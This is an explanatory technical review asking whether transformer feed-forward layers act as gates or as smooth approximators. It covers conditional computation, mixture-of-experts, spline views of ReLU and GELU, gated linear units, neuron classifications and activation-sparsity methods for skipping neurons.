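# Transformer feed-forward layers as gates: evidence, tests and limits

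## Feed-forward layers, gates and conditional computation

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers before predicting the next token. Each layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information from one position in the text to another. The feed-forward layer, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each position separately.

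According to Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, the MLP holds roughly two thirds of a layer's parameters. Researchers still understand it less well than attention. Part of the reason, as Boix-Adsera (2025) notes in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, is that they can plot attention patterns but can't easily inspect MLPs in the same way.

One proposal is that feed-forward layers act as gates, putting most inputs through a nearly linear map and applying strongly nonlinear processing only to the rest. A competing view is that they approximate a smooth function without making any decisions. Most of the direct evidence comes from small models, especially GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Much of the evidence comes from single-author preprints from 2026, and it may not apply to the far larger models now in use.

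### One token through one layer

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and gives each token a vector of 768 numbers. This vector is the residual stream. Attention and feed-forward layers never replace it; they add their outputs to it. Modular's *Transformer block*, a software company's tutorial on GPT-2, sets out the two additions that make up a layer:

x ← x + Attention(LN(x))

x ← x + MLP(LN(x))

LN stands for layer normalization, which shifts and rescales the vector's entries to a standard mean and spread so that training stays stable. Attention then computes a weighted mix of information from this position and earlier ones, and the layer adds that mix to the stream. The MLP gets a normalized copy of the result, and the layer adds its output too. The vector has 768 entries at every stage. Because of the addition, an MLP with an output of zero leaves the token's vector exactly as it was. (The Pythia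 models, another family that researchers often study, run attention and MLP side by side instead of one after the other.)

With x now standing for the normalized vector that enters it, the MLP computes

MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

Here W_in is a 3,072 × 768 matrix, so multiplying by it expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, each the pre-activation of one hidden neuron. The activation function σ acts on each number separately, and W_out maps the result back to 768 numbers. GPT-2 uses GELU as σ, whose output is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for strongly positive ones. A similar but simpler function, ReLU, returns max(0, z) and is enough for most of the examples below.

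It helps to write the same formula as a sum over neurons. If z_i is the pre-activation of neuron i and v_i is the i-th column of W_out, then

MLP(x) = b_out + Σ σ(z_i) · v_i

Each neuron owns a fixed direction v_i, and the input only settles how much of that direction the neuron adds. (Descriptions of these layers as key-value memories start from this sum.)

σ is the only nonlinear part of the formula. Without it, the formula becomes W_out · (W_in · x + b_in) + b_out, which simplifies to Ax + b, with A = W_out · W_in and b = W_out · b_in + b_out. This is a single affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant. In GPT-2 Small, the two matrices and their biases have about 4.7 million parameters per layer, while A and b would have about 590,000, so seven eighths of the parameters would be redundant without σ.

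If two neurons take a single number x and compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), the sum of their outputs is the absolute value |x|. Without the activation function σ, here ReLU, the sum would be x − x, which is zero for every input.

### Perplexity, R² and ablation

A language model's loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20.

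R² measures how well a prediction accounts for variation. If a layer's outputs have a variance of 10 and the prediction's errors have a variance of 2, R² is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. On data not used for the fit, R² can be negative, which means that predicting the average would have been more accurate.

The most important prediction in this subject is the linear surrogate, the affine map Wx + b that best reproduces a layer's outputs on sample data. Its R² on held-out data is the layer's linear R², and the part of the output it misses is the nonlinear residual. The surrogate can differ completely from the map that remains after deleting σ, though the two are easy to confuse. In the absolute-value example, deleting σ gives zero. But if all the sample inputs are positive, the best affine fit is x itself, with an R² of 1. If the inputs are spread evenly around zero, the best fit is a flat line, with an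 R² of 0. Whether a layer is "nearly linear" therefore depends on the inputs as much as on the weights.

Ablation means removing a component to see what changes. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, zeroed the output of GPT-2 Small's last MLP (layer 11, counting from zero) on Wikipedia text, and perplexity rose from 32.3 to 37.7, or 16.9%. That increase measures the value of the whole layer on that text rather than the value of its nonlinearity, since zeroing the output also removes whatever a plain matrix could have done. To isolate the nonlinearity, one has to replace the layer with the linear surrogate and measure the loss again.

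### Where conditional computation came from

The idea that a network might use only some of its parts for a given input predates transformers. Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, proposed "conditional computation" because, in most machine learning models, the computation needed for a prediction grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In a decision tree, it can grow with the logarithm of that number. Each test rules out a whole subtree, so twenty yes-or-no tests are enough to pick one leaf out of about a million.

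Bengio started from dropout, a training method that switches off units at random, and proposed switching them off "in a learned and optimized way" instead. One group of hidden units would multiply the outputs of another group. When a gating unit output exactly zero, the network would not need to compute the unit it multiplied. Unlike a decision tree, which sends each input down exactly one path, this design would let many gates be open at once, in different combinations.

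Hard gates are difficult to train by gradient descent because a threshold has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, compared ways around this problem on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their network had 2,000 linear "expert" units, each with a gating unit, and was constrained so that about 10% of the gates were non-zero on average. The best method treated the threshold as the identity when computing gradients, and reached a test error of 1.39%, against 1.60% for ordinary rectified gates under the same constraint. In principle, only about 200 of the experts had to run for each image, but the paper's appendix calls this efficiency gain theoretical, and the results don't include running times.

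Davis and Arel (2013), in *Low-Rank Approximations for Conditional Feedforward Computation in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed skipping individual neurons in an ordinary ReLU network. A neuron with a negative pre-activation outputs zero, so it can be skipped if the sign can be predicted with little computation. They predicted the sign with a compressed copy of the weight matrix. On MNIST the error rose from 1.40% to 1.43%. On photographs of house numbers it rose from 9.31% to 9.67% with a fairly detailed copy, and to 19.40% with a very coarse one. These experiments showed that the predictions were good enough, but they did not save any computation, because "to simplify prototyping" Davis and Arel computed each layer in full and then multiplied the neurons predicted to be off by zero.

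Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made the saving real at scale. Their mixture-of-experts layer consists of many separate feed-forward networks, the experts E_i, and a small gating network G that gives each expert a weight:

y = Σ G(x)_i · E_i(x)

The gating network keeps only the k largest scores and sets the other weights to exactly zero, and where the weight is zero the program does not run the expert. The hardware set the size of the pieces. Graphics processors are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, so it pays to switch large blocks rather than single neurons. In one comparison every model ran 4 experts per token at about the same total cost. The model with 4,096 experts to choose from reached a perplexity 24% lower than models of equal cost without that choice. The largest of these layers held 137 billion parameters. (The surrounding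 networks were recurrent ones, but such layers are now common in large transformers.)

### Skipping work and ignoring it

The sum in the mixture-of-experts formula is the same whether the program skips an expert or runs it and multiplies its output by zero, so the formula doesn't show whether a system saves computation. The term "conditional computation" covers both cases.

In the strict sense of conditional computation, the input determines which parts of the network run, and the rest are skipped. Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024) use this sense in *Conditional computation in neural networks* when they compare such networks with software, where a system may contain millions of lines of code but branches and loops let it execute only a handful at any moment. In the looser sense, every part runs, but the input determines which parts affect the result. Davis and Arel's experiment was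 conditional only in the looser sense.

At best, a standard transformer MLP is conditional in which computations matter to the output, since it runs all of them for every input. Balogh describes a "fast path" and a "slow path" in GPT-2 Small's last layer, but states that all 3,072 neurons compute their activations and pass through W_out on either path. His distinction is about which computation matters to the output.

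A dense layer might still contain something like experts. Boix-Adsera tested for this by training small replacements for the middle MLPs of three models with 70 to 410 million parameters. For a given number of active neurons, mixture-of-experts replacements reproduced the original layer better than dense ones did. This advantage mostly disappeared when he fed the layers random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real inputs.

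This is good evidence that the layer's inputs have a sparse structure that a router can exploit. It is weaker evidence of gating, because Boix-Adsera proves that sparse experts can closely approximate any linear function when each input combines only a few entries from a dictionary of nearly perpendicular directions. For example, if every input is one of d perpendicular unit vectors, then d single-neuron experts, with one active at a time, perfectly reproduce the identity function, which involves no decision. A layer can therefore pass this kind of test while applying the same linear function to every input.

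### Three claims under one word

"Gating" in an ordinary MLP can mean at least three things, and evidence that an MLP gates in the weakest sense does not show that it gates in the others.

The weakest claim is neuron-level gating, in which each neuron passes or blocks its own contribution depending on the input. For ReLU this is true by definition, since max(0, z) equals z multiplied by a switch that is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Bengio and colleagues already described a rectifier this way, as a nonlinear gate times a linear expert. For GELU the claim holds approximately, because the switch is soft. The claim also holds for a network with random weights, so we learn almost nothing from it about what training has produced.

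Token-level routing is the claim that a trained layer as a whole treats tokens as two distinct kinds, processing some almost linearly and others strongly nonlinearly. This could easily be false, because the size of the nonlinear residual will vary from token to token in any MLP that is not exactly linear, and a long tail of large values is still part of one distribution. Sorting tokens by residual size does not by itself show that there are two kinds. Balogh labels the quarter of tokens with the smallest residuals "linear" and the top 5% "highly nonlinear", but percentile cutoffs would produce those two groups from any data. Evidence for two kinds has to come from something else, such as neurons that switch together at the same point.

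The strongest claim is that a decision variable in the layer controls how each token is processed, as the condition in an if-statement controls which lines of a program run. A mixture-of-experts router fits this description by design, because its scores determine which weights process the token. For an ordinary MLP, testing the claim requires changing the supposed variable while keeping the input fixed, then checking whether the processing changes. A neuron can closely track the difference between easy and hard tokens without controlling how they are processed. Balogh reports this of the neuron at the center of his account, which he calls "diagnostic, not causal". A researcher can also supply the decision variable by attaching a gate from outside, as Balogh does in his other preprint with a small classifier that chooses between the MLP and its linear surrogate.

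### The smooth approximation account

According to the rival account, neurons do switch, but the switching does not mean much. Balogh argues against this account but states it fairly: the layer has to turn one 768-number vector into another, and it fits the required function with thousands of nearly linear pieces, much as short straight lines can fit a curve. The account has solid mathematical support. Balestriero and Baraniuk proved in 2018 that a network with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU divides its input space into regions and applies one affine map in each, with no jumps at the borders. Balogh accepts this result, so the disagreement is over what the borders are for.

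A layer can approximate x² between 0 and 1 with a thousand ReLU neurons, each a perfect gate that switches on at its own evenly spaced threshold. The slope rises by the same tiny amount at every threshold, so nobody would describe the function as a thousand decisions. The slope of |x|, however, changes at a single point, so "if x is positive return x, otherwise return −x" is a complete and natural description. Both layers consist of the same parts but differ in how concentrated the bending is. For a trained model, it also matters whether real tokens fall on either side of the bend or all along it. The two accounts are therefore ends of a range, and a layer could sit somewhere between them, or at different places for different tokens.

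The best way to interpret a model depends on which account is closer to the truth. If tokens fall into two kinds, it makes sense to look for the condition that separates them, replace the layer with a matrix for the near-linear tokens, and concentrate on the rest. If a decision variable also exists, one could read it to see which treatment a token got, or set it to change the treatment. Under the smooth account, a list of active neurons would mostly record how the network happened to divide the function into pieces. Slopes and local fits, which measure how the output changes when the input moves a little, would be the useful tools, and the layer's behavior on one input would be a reasonable guide to its behavior on nearby inputs.

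## How activation functions switch neurons on and off

One can rewrite any ReLU layer, exactly, so that its gates appear in the formula. If D(x) is a matrix with each hidden neuron's switch (1 for on, 0 for off) on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, then

MLP(x) = W_out · D(x) · (W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

The weights and biases are the same for every token, so all of the layer's nonlinearity comes from D(x). As long as D stays fixed, the layer is an affine map with the matrix

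A = W_out · D · W_in = Σ v_i · w_iᵀ (summed over the neurons that are on)

where w_i holds the input weights of neuron i and v_i is the direction it adds to the output. When a neuron switches on, its term joins the sum and A changes abruptly. The output doesn't jump, though, because the neuron contributes z_i · v_i, and z_i is zero at the point of switching. A neuron that has only just switched on makes almost no difference.

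GELU has the same form as ReLU but a softer gate. Its formula is z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z, so the diagonal of D(x) holds values between 0 and 1. The gate is 0.02 at z = −2, 0.16 at −1, 0.5 at 0, 0.84 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, wrote that GELU weights inputs by their magnitude, while ReLU gates them by their sign.

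*A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) gives another way to see it. Suppose a neuron compared z with a random threshold from a normal distribution and passed z on only if z was higher. Its average output would be exactly GELU. Other threshold distributions give other common activation functions, and a threshold that is always zero gives ReLU. (Nothing in the real network is random, since the neuron outputs the average.)

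The softness of a gate depends on its pre-activation, and many pre-activations in GPT-2 Small are small. Balogh counts a neuron as firing when its output exceeds 0.1, where a GELU gate is only about 57% open. He singles out seven neurons in the last layer that fire for most tokens. On average, their outputs exceed 0.1 for 74.5% of tokens but exceed 1.0, where the gate is about 87% open, for only 23.4%. So for roughly half of all tokens, these neurons count as firing with a gate between 57% and 87% open.

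### Regions of input space

Each neuron in a ReLU layer has a flat boundary in the input space, the set of points where its pre-activation is zero. Together, these boundaries divide the space into regions. No gate changes within a region, so each region has its own affine map. In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) write the output as A[x]x + B[x], where the matrix A[x] and the offset B[x] depend only on which region x is in. This is a spline, a function made of simple pieces that fit together.

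With two input numbers and three neurons, the boundaries are three lines, which divide the plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight possible on/off settings never occurs. In a layer with thousands of neurons and hundreds of input dimensions, the number of possible regions is enormous, and two different tokens will rarely share one. A single region is therefore much too small to count as a processing path. Useful routing would require large groups of regions, with similar maps within each group and clearly different maps between groups.

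The spline description also explains how one kind of layer can fit such different functions. ReLU is the larger of two affine functions, 0 and z, and a maximum of affine functions can only bend upward. Negative entries in W_out let the whole layer bend downward too. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that such a layer can approximate any continuous function, with a bound on the squared error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of hidden neurons. Because the layer can fit both a gentle curve and something close to an if-statement, we can't infer from its gated form which one training has produced.

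Strictly, this theory covers GPT-2 only by approximation, because GELU has no straight pieces. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, extended it to smooth gates. ReLU compares the scores 0 and z and uses whichever function has the higher score. In the soft version, each function gets a weight in proportion to the exponential of its score, and the output is

z · eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ) + 0 · 1 / (1 + eᶻ) = z · sigmoid(z)

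which is a common activation function called SiLU or Swish. A parameter β sets how sharp the choice is. As β approaches 1, the function becomes ReLU. At β = 0.5 it is SiLU, and as β approaches 0 every gate gets stuck half open, so the neuron outputs z/2 and is linear. GELU is close to z · sigmoid(1.7z), which corresponds to a β of about 0.63.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) concludes that a smooth activation function needs a probabilistic region code instead of a binary one, so that a token near a boundary belongs partly to both sides. Training can still sharpen a gate by making the neuron's input weights larger, since a GELU neuron with pre-activations in the hundreds behaves almost exactly like a ReLU neuron.

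### Keys and values

The spline description covers where gates change, but not what kind of text opens them or what the neurons then add. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed an answer in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They treat a neuron's input weights as a key, a pattern that the token's vector can match more or less closely. The neuron's output vector is the value, which the layer adds in proportion to the match. The formula is the same sum over neurons as before.

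"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examines a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per feed-forward layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, graduate students in language processing read the 25 training passages that activated it most. They found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 65% to 80% of the passages fitted a pattern. One neuron in the first layer responded most to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to passages about television shows.

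The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues turned each value into a prediction of the next word and compared it with the word that followed the passage that activated the neuron most. The two agreed for almost no neurons in the lower ten layers and for at most 3.5% in the upper ones. The upper-layer rate is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it leaves most neurons unexplained.

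A feed-forward layer also differs from a classic key-value memory in a way that matters for gating. In the memory, the weights of all the keys must add up to 1, so a strong match for one key lowers the weights of the others. In a feed-forward layer, each gate depends only on its own neuron's pre-activation, so a strong match for one neuron doesn't suppress the others. The layer usually blends hundreds of values instead of looking one up. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activated 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer, and that in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it.

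If 10% to 50% of neurons are active for a typical input, the average neuron is open for at least a tenth of all tokens, which is far more than 25 passages. The students' labels describe the text that activates a neuron most strongly, but the condition that opens its gate at all may be much broader and harder to name.

### Mutually exclusive neurons without a decision

Balogh anticipates the objection that "binary routing" is just a new name for how ReLU works. He answers that some pairs of neurons in GPT-2 Small fire together far less often than their individual firing rates would predict, and that training produces this pattern. He calls it "a hard IF/ELSE in the learned weights".

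The absolute-value example from earlier is a good test of that inference. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) can never both be positive, so the two neurons are perfectly exclusive. Their sum is |x|, which it is reasonable to describe as a branch. But suppose the layer subtracts them instead:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

This holds for every x. Both gates still flip at the same point, and the two neurons still never fire together, but the layer now computes the identity function and treats positive and negative inputs in the same way. Only the sign of one output weight has changed, so a record of which neurons fired would not distinguish this layer from the previous one.

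The same thing happens with GELU, where the difference between the two neurons is also exactly x. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) works out their sum:

GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x · erf(x/√2)

Here erf is a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. At x = 3 the sum is 2.99, which is nearly |x|. Close to zero the sum is about 0.8x², a parabola with no kink. So the same pair of neurons acts like a switch on tokens with large pre-activations and like a smooth curve on tokens with small ones.

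Exclusive neurons can also approximate a curve that involves no decision at all. Take x² between −1 and 1, and use four neurons that switch on as x rises past 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75:

0.25 · ReLU(x) + 0.5 · ReLU(x − 0.25) + 0.5 · ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.5 · ReLU(x − 0.75)

Adding four mirror-image neurons, with −x in place of x, then gives eight straight pieces, each 0.25 wide, which touch x² at their ends. On a piece that runs from a to b, the line lies above the curve by (x − a)(b − x). This gap is largest at the midpoint, where it equals 0.25²/4, or 1/64.

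As x moves from −1 to 1, each of the eight gates flips once, and the four neurons on the left never fire together with the four on the right. We could write this layer as a chain of eight if-statements, though their conditions would reflect the choice of grid rather than the function. If we moved the breakpoints by half a piece, the gates would flip in new places, but the output would change by at most 1/64. By contrast, moving the kink in |x| by the same distance, 0.125, changes the output by 0.125 over most of the range.

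Exclusivity is therefore evidence that two neurons' input weights make them respond to largely separate parts of the input space. Whether the layer processes those parts differently depends on the output weights and on where real tokens fall. Balogh's case for routing has to rest on his other evidence, which takes the layer's output into account.

### Layers with a written-in gate

In a ReLU or GELU neuron, the gate and the signal come from the same number. A strong positive signal always opens its own gate, so the neuron can't hold it back. Most recent language models use a different layer, the gated linear unit (GLU), which computes the gate separately:

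MLP(x) = W_out · (Swish(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_in · x))

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. This version is SwiGLU. GeGLU replaces Swish with GELU, and ReGLU replaces it with ReLU. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) describes SwiGLU as the most common choice in recent large models. Llama and OLMo models use SwiGLU, while Google's Gemma models use GeGLU.

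A neuron in a gated layer has two sets of input weights, one for the gate and one for the signal. If the gate's pre-activation is 2 and the signal is −3, the neuron outputs Swish(2) · (−3), or about −5.3, so it subtracts a multiple of its output vector, which a ReLU neuron can't do. The gate can also amplify the signal, because Swish has no upper limit. The spline description doesn't carry over directly. Even where every gate in a ReGLU layer stays on the same side of zero, each open neuron multiplies two linear functions of x, so the layer is quadratic in that region instead of affine.

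Noam Shazeer tested these variants in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) and found that they improved results. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) later compared them in models with 223 million parameters each. Replacing ReLU with the smoother GELU barely changed the final training loss, from 1.865 to 1.863, while adding the separate multiplication lowered it to 1.807 with GeGLU and 1.806 with SwiGLU.

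Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of these layers, attributing it, "as all else, to divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the theoretical reasons are still poorly understood.

### Multiplication without a switch

The bilinear layer has no activation function. It multiplies two linear maps, (W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_in · x), and then applies W_out. Belrose and Rigg (2025) say in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* that it performs about as well as SwiGLU and ReGLU.

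On a question-answering test in Shazeer's experiments, the bilinear model gave exactly the right answer 83.82% of the time, against 83.42% for SwiGLU. On F1, which includes partial credit, the bilinear model scored 91.06 and SwiGLU 91.03. Each variant was fine-tuned only once, so it is safest to call the results a tie.

Each bilinear neuron computes (w_gate · x)(w_in · x), so the layer's output is a quadratic function of its input. With one input number and both weights set to 1, a single neuron computes x² exactly, while it took eight ReLU neurons to approximate x² within 1/64. A bilinear neuron has no "off" state, because its output is zero only where one of its two factors is exactly zero, and is nonzero on either side.

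Multiplying two different linear functions seems to be enough to give gated layers most of their advantage over ordinary ones, so that advantage probably doesn't depend on switching neurons on and off. This undercuts one argument for routing, which is that gated layers do better because switching improves a network's performance.

A trained SwiGLU model may still use its switches even if a bilinear transformer matches its score, because two networks can reach the same score in different ways. The bilinear transformer also keeps the nonlinearity in attention and normalization, and its stacked quadratic layers can compute functions far more complicated than a quadratic.

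### Six kinds of gated neuron

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared neurons' weights to find out how the gates in real models relate to the signals they control. Each gated neuron has three weight vectors, for the gate, the input signal and the output. They measured the angles between these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They treated two vectors as unrelated if their similarity was between −0.5 and 0.5, and sorted every neuron in 12 models into six classes.

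The table gives the classes and their counts in OLMo-7B, which has 352,256 such neurons. "Aligned" means that the gate and output weights point in similar or opposite directions.

| Class | Input and output weights | Gate and output weights | Typical effect when the gate is open | Neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Aligned | Strengthens the direction that opened the gate | 260 (0.1%) |
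| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Unrelated | Strengthens a direction if a separate condition holds | 122,347 (34.7%) |
| Depletion | Opposite | Aligned | Weakens the direction that opened the gate | 847 (0.2%) |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | Weakens a direction if a separate condition holds | 12,483 (3.5%) |
| Proportional change | Unrelated | Aligned | Adds or subtracts the gate's direction, depending on another signal | 23,942 (6.8%) |
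| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Adds a direction unlike either input | 192,377 (54.6%) |

(The counts include neurons that Gerstner and Schütze call atypical, whose gate and input weights don't relate to each other in the usual way for their class.)

For example, a conditional enrichment neuron might have input and output weights that both match the word "review", and gate weights that match a prediction that a verb comes next. When the model predicts a verb, the neuron strengthens whatever evidence for or against "review" is already in the residual stream. Otherwise, the gate stays nearly closed.

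The mix of classes changes with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of all neurons fall outside the orthogonal-output class, but in layers 7 to 11 the share reaches 50%. More than 80% of these neurons do conditional enrichment. Fewer neurons fall outside the class in the late layers, and those that do are often proportional-change or depletion neurons. All 12 models show a similar shift, with the median similarity between input and output weights positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end.

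These results could not have come from chance. OLMo-7B's vectors have 4,096 entries, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine of around 0.016, far below the cutoff of 0.5.

Conditional enrichment looks like the best case so far for a real condition, since the gate and the signal have different weights, which are nearly perpendicular in most neurons. But perpendicular weights can still respond to the same concept. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze found several neurons that work like this and called the pattern "double checking". In one OLMo neuron, the gate and input weights both respond to signs that the next word is "well". Its strongest activation in their sample came after "Oh", in a text that continued with ", well". Here the gate makes a pattern detector more precise.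 A neuron with (1, 0) for both sets of weights would activate positively on half of the plane, but one with (1, 0) and (0, 1) does so on only a quarter.

Gerstner and Schütze's case studies also suggest that a closed gate can still have an effect. Swish is slightly negative for moderately negative inputs, and one depletion neuron in OLMo's last layer seems to depend on that. When the word "again" is already a plausible continuation, the neuron's gate value is weakly negative and its input signal is positive. Their product is negative, so the neuron reinforces "again", although its weights suggest that it should suppress the word. For their main case studies, Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons that were easy to interpret, all from the last few layers, and they did not run ablations, so it is unclear how common this effect is or how much the model depends on it.

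They also found that depletion-type neurons appear mostly in the late layers of gated models, whereas earlier work had found them mostly in the early layers of GPT-2. Most of the evidence on routing comes from older models, and findings about individual neurons in GPT-2 may not transfer to newer ones. The classes are also limited as evidence for token-level routing, because each neuron has its own gate and the weight angles within a neuron can't show whether thousands of gates open and close together for particular tokens.

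### Freezing the gates

If all the gates stay fixed, even a SwiGLU network becomes linear. Golden (2025) uses this fact to turn a model's entire computation on one input into a set of matrices in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (also titled *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*).

For a given input x*, Golden computes Swish(W_gate · x*) and from then on treats the result as a constant. The rest of the layer multiplies W_in · x by fixed numbers and applies W_out, which is linear in x. He also freezes the divisor in each normalization step and the weights that attention puts on each position. The linear layers in these models have no bias terms, so no constants remain. The vector from which the model predicts the next token is then a sum with one matrix for each input token:

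y* = Σ J_i(x*) · x_i*

Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes, and he computes it while treating the gates as constants. In tests on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, the sum matched the real output with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. He applied the method to models with up to 70 billion parameters.

As Golden says, the match holds only at x* itself. For example, a bilinear neuron that computes x² has a gate value of 3 at x = 3, so the frozen map is 3x, which gives the correct output of 9. At x = 3.1, the frozen map gives 9.3, but the true output is 9.61 because the gate is now 3.1. The ordinary slope at x = 3 is 6, which predicts nearby changes well, but multiplying it by the input gives 18 instead of 9. ReLU layers don't have this problem because their gates stay at 0 or 1 throughout a region, so the same map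 works for every input in it. SwiGLU gates change whenever a change in the input affects their pre-activations, so the matrices must be recomputed for each new sentence.

An exact match at a single input is also easy to get, because for any nonzero input x and output y, the matrix y · xᵀ / |x|² maps x to y, whatever function produced y. So the tiny error confirms that Golden's calculation is correct, but it isn't evidence that language models are close to linear.

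Golden's more informative finding is that a few directions account for most of the matrices' effect, and that these directions often correspond to relevant words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama-3.2-3B continues with "most", the strongest input directions matched words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the strongest output directions matched "most" and "one". This makes the method useful for examining one prediction at a time. Judging whether a layer is nearly linear requires a single matrix that works for many tokens, as the linear surrogate must.

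## Whether inactive neurons can be skipped

Neuron-level gating can save time if only a few neurons matter for a given token and a predictor can identify them in advance with little computation. A program could then skip the rest, and the layer would do conditional computation in the strict sense. Davis and Arel showed in 2013 that such predictions can work in small image classifiers, though their experiments didn't save any computation.

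In "The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon" (2022), Li and colleagues reported that many neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layer output zero for any one input, a pattern called activation sparsity, although standard training does not reward it. Zhang and colleagues had made a similar observation in "MoEfication" (2021) and used it to split a trained layer into groups of neurons that could serve as experts. "Deja Vu" (2023) predicted which neurons and attention heads a token would need, without changing the model's weights.

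*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) classes both MoEfication and Deja Vu as predictor-based methods, in which a small network uses the layer's input to estimate which neurons, or groups of neurons, the program can skip. Early methods of this kind mainly targeted ReLU layers, where an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. Skipping such a neuron doesn't change the layer's output, so errors arise only when the predictor wrongly marks an active neuron as inactive.

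### Sparsity without exact zeros

SwiGLU neurons almost never output exactly zero. One remedy is to switch back to ReLU, which *Stochastic activations* (2025) tried when fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model. This produced 80% zeros, but the resulting model was "not competitive".

In the same analysis, many neurons in the ReLU model had input weights less than a thousandth of the average size. A neuron like that is off for nearly every token, so one could delete it permanently, and counting its zeros provides no evidence of gating.

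Another difficulty is knowing early enough which neurons to skip. A SwiGLU layer has three matrices of equal size, for the gate, the signal and the output. The product of gate and signal shows how much each neuron contributes, but as *SGA-Sparse* (2026) points out, it comes too late to save work on the first two matrices. Suppose that 70% of the neurons can be skipped for some token. Waiting for the product saves 70% of the work on the output matrix, or 23% of the layer's work. Choosing by the gate alone means computing the gate matrix in full and saving 70% of the other two, or 47% of the layer's work. Only a perfect predictor that needed no computation would save the whole 70%.

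"Inactive" also needs a definition when nothing is exactly zero. Szatkowski and colleagues keep the largest values in a vector, ignoring sign, until they make up a chosen fraction of the total absolute value, and set the rest to zero. With values of 6, −3, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and a fraction of 0.9, the rule keeps the first two and sets the other three to zero, so the sparsity is 60%. They then look for a model's critical sparsity, which they define as the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy, so a model that scored 70% may drop to 69.3%.

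The tests covered Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen 2.5 models on nine question-answering and language tasks. The product of gate and signal tolerated more sparsity than any other vector inside the layer. Critical sparsity generally rose with model size, but it also varied a lot between tasks, so the share of neurons a given model can do without depends on the task.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, measured what a perfect choice would cost. They computed every neuron's output, kept the largest 30% and dropped the rest. For most models, perplexity rose by less than 3%. This can't save time by itself, because it requires the full computation first, so they built a cheap substitute with two stages:

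1. The program drops the smallest entries of the layer's input and multiplies what remains by a compressed four-bit copy of the gate and signal weights. This gives a rough estimate of each neuron's output.
2. It selects the neurons whose estimates exceed a threshold and computes only those, with the original weights.

Errors in the first stage can only change which neurons the program selects, because the rough values are not used in the output itself. The top neurons estimated from the reduced input overlapped with the true ones by about 82%, averaged over 512 tokens. Two random selections of 30% of the neurons would overlap by about 30%.

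Across ten models from six families, Liu and colleagues report text generation up to 1.99 times as fast when the layers do 70% less work, counting the first stage. Skipping neurons saves time because the program doesn't have to move their weights from memory to the processor, and moving weights takes most of the time when generating text for one user. This is conditional computation in the strict sense, applied to single neurons in models not designed for it.

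### Skipping does not require switches

Liu and colleagues plotted the neuron outputs in one layer of Qwen3-8B and found a single sharp peak at zero, with no gap between an active and an inactive group. The distribution resembles a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides. In an exact Laplace distribution, the smallest 70% of values by magnitude account for only 12% of the sum of squares, and even in a normal distribution they account for only 22%. Dropping most neurons can therefore do little harm simply because their outputs vary in size, even if the neurons are not switched off most of the time.

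Szatkowski and colleagues also found that a layer's raw input, which hasn't been through any gate in that layer, tolerated about as much sparsity as the gate values did. They think the gate values might tolerate more than the input in models above roughly 30 billion parameters. At the sizes they tested, though, a vector's tolerance for skipping is weak evidence that it came from a gate.

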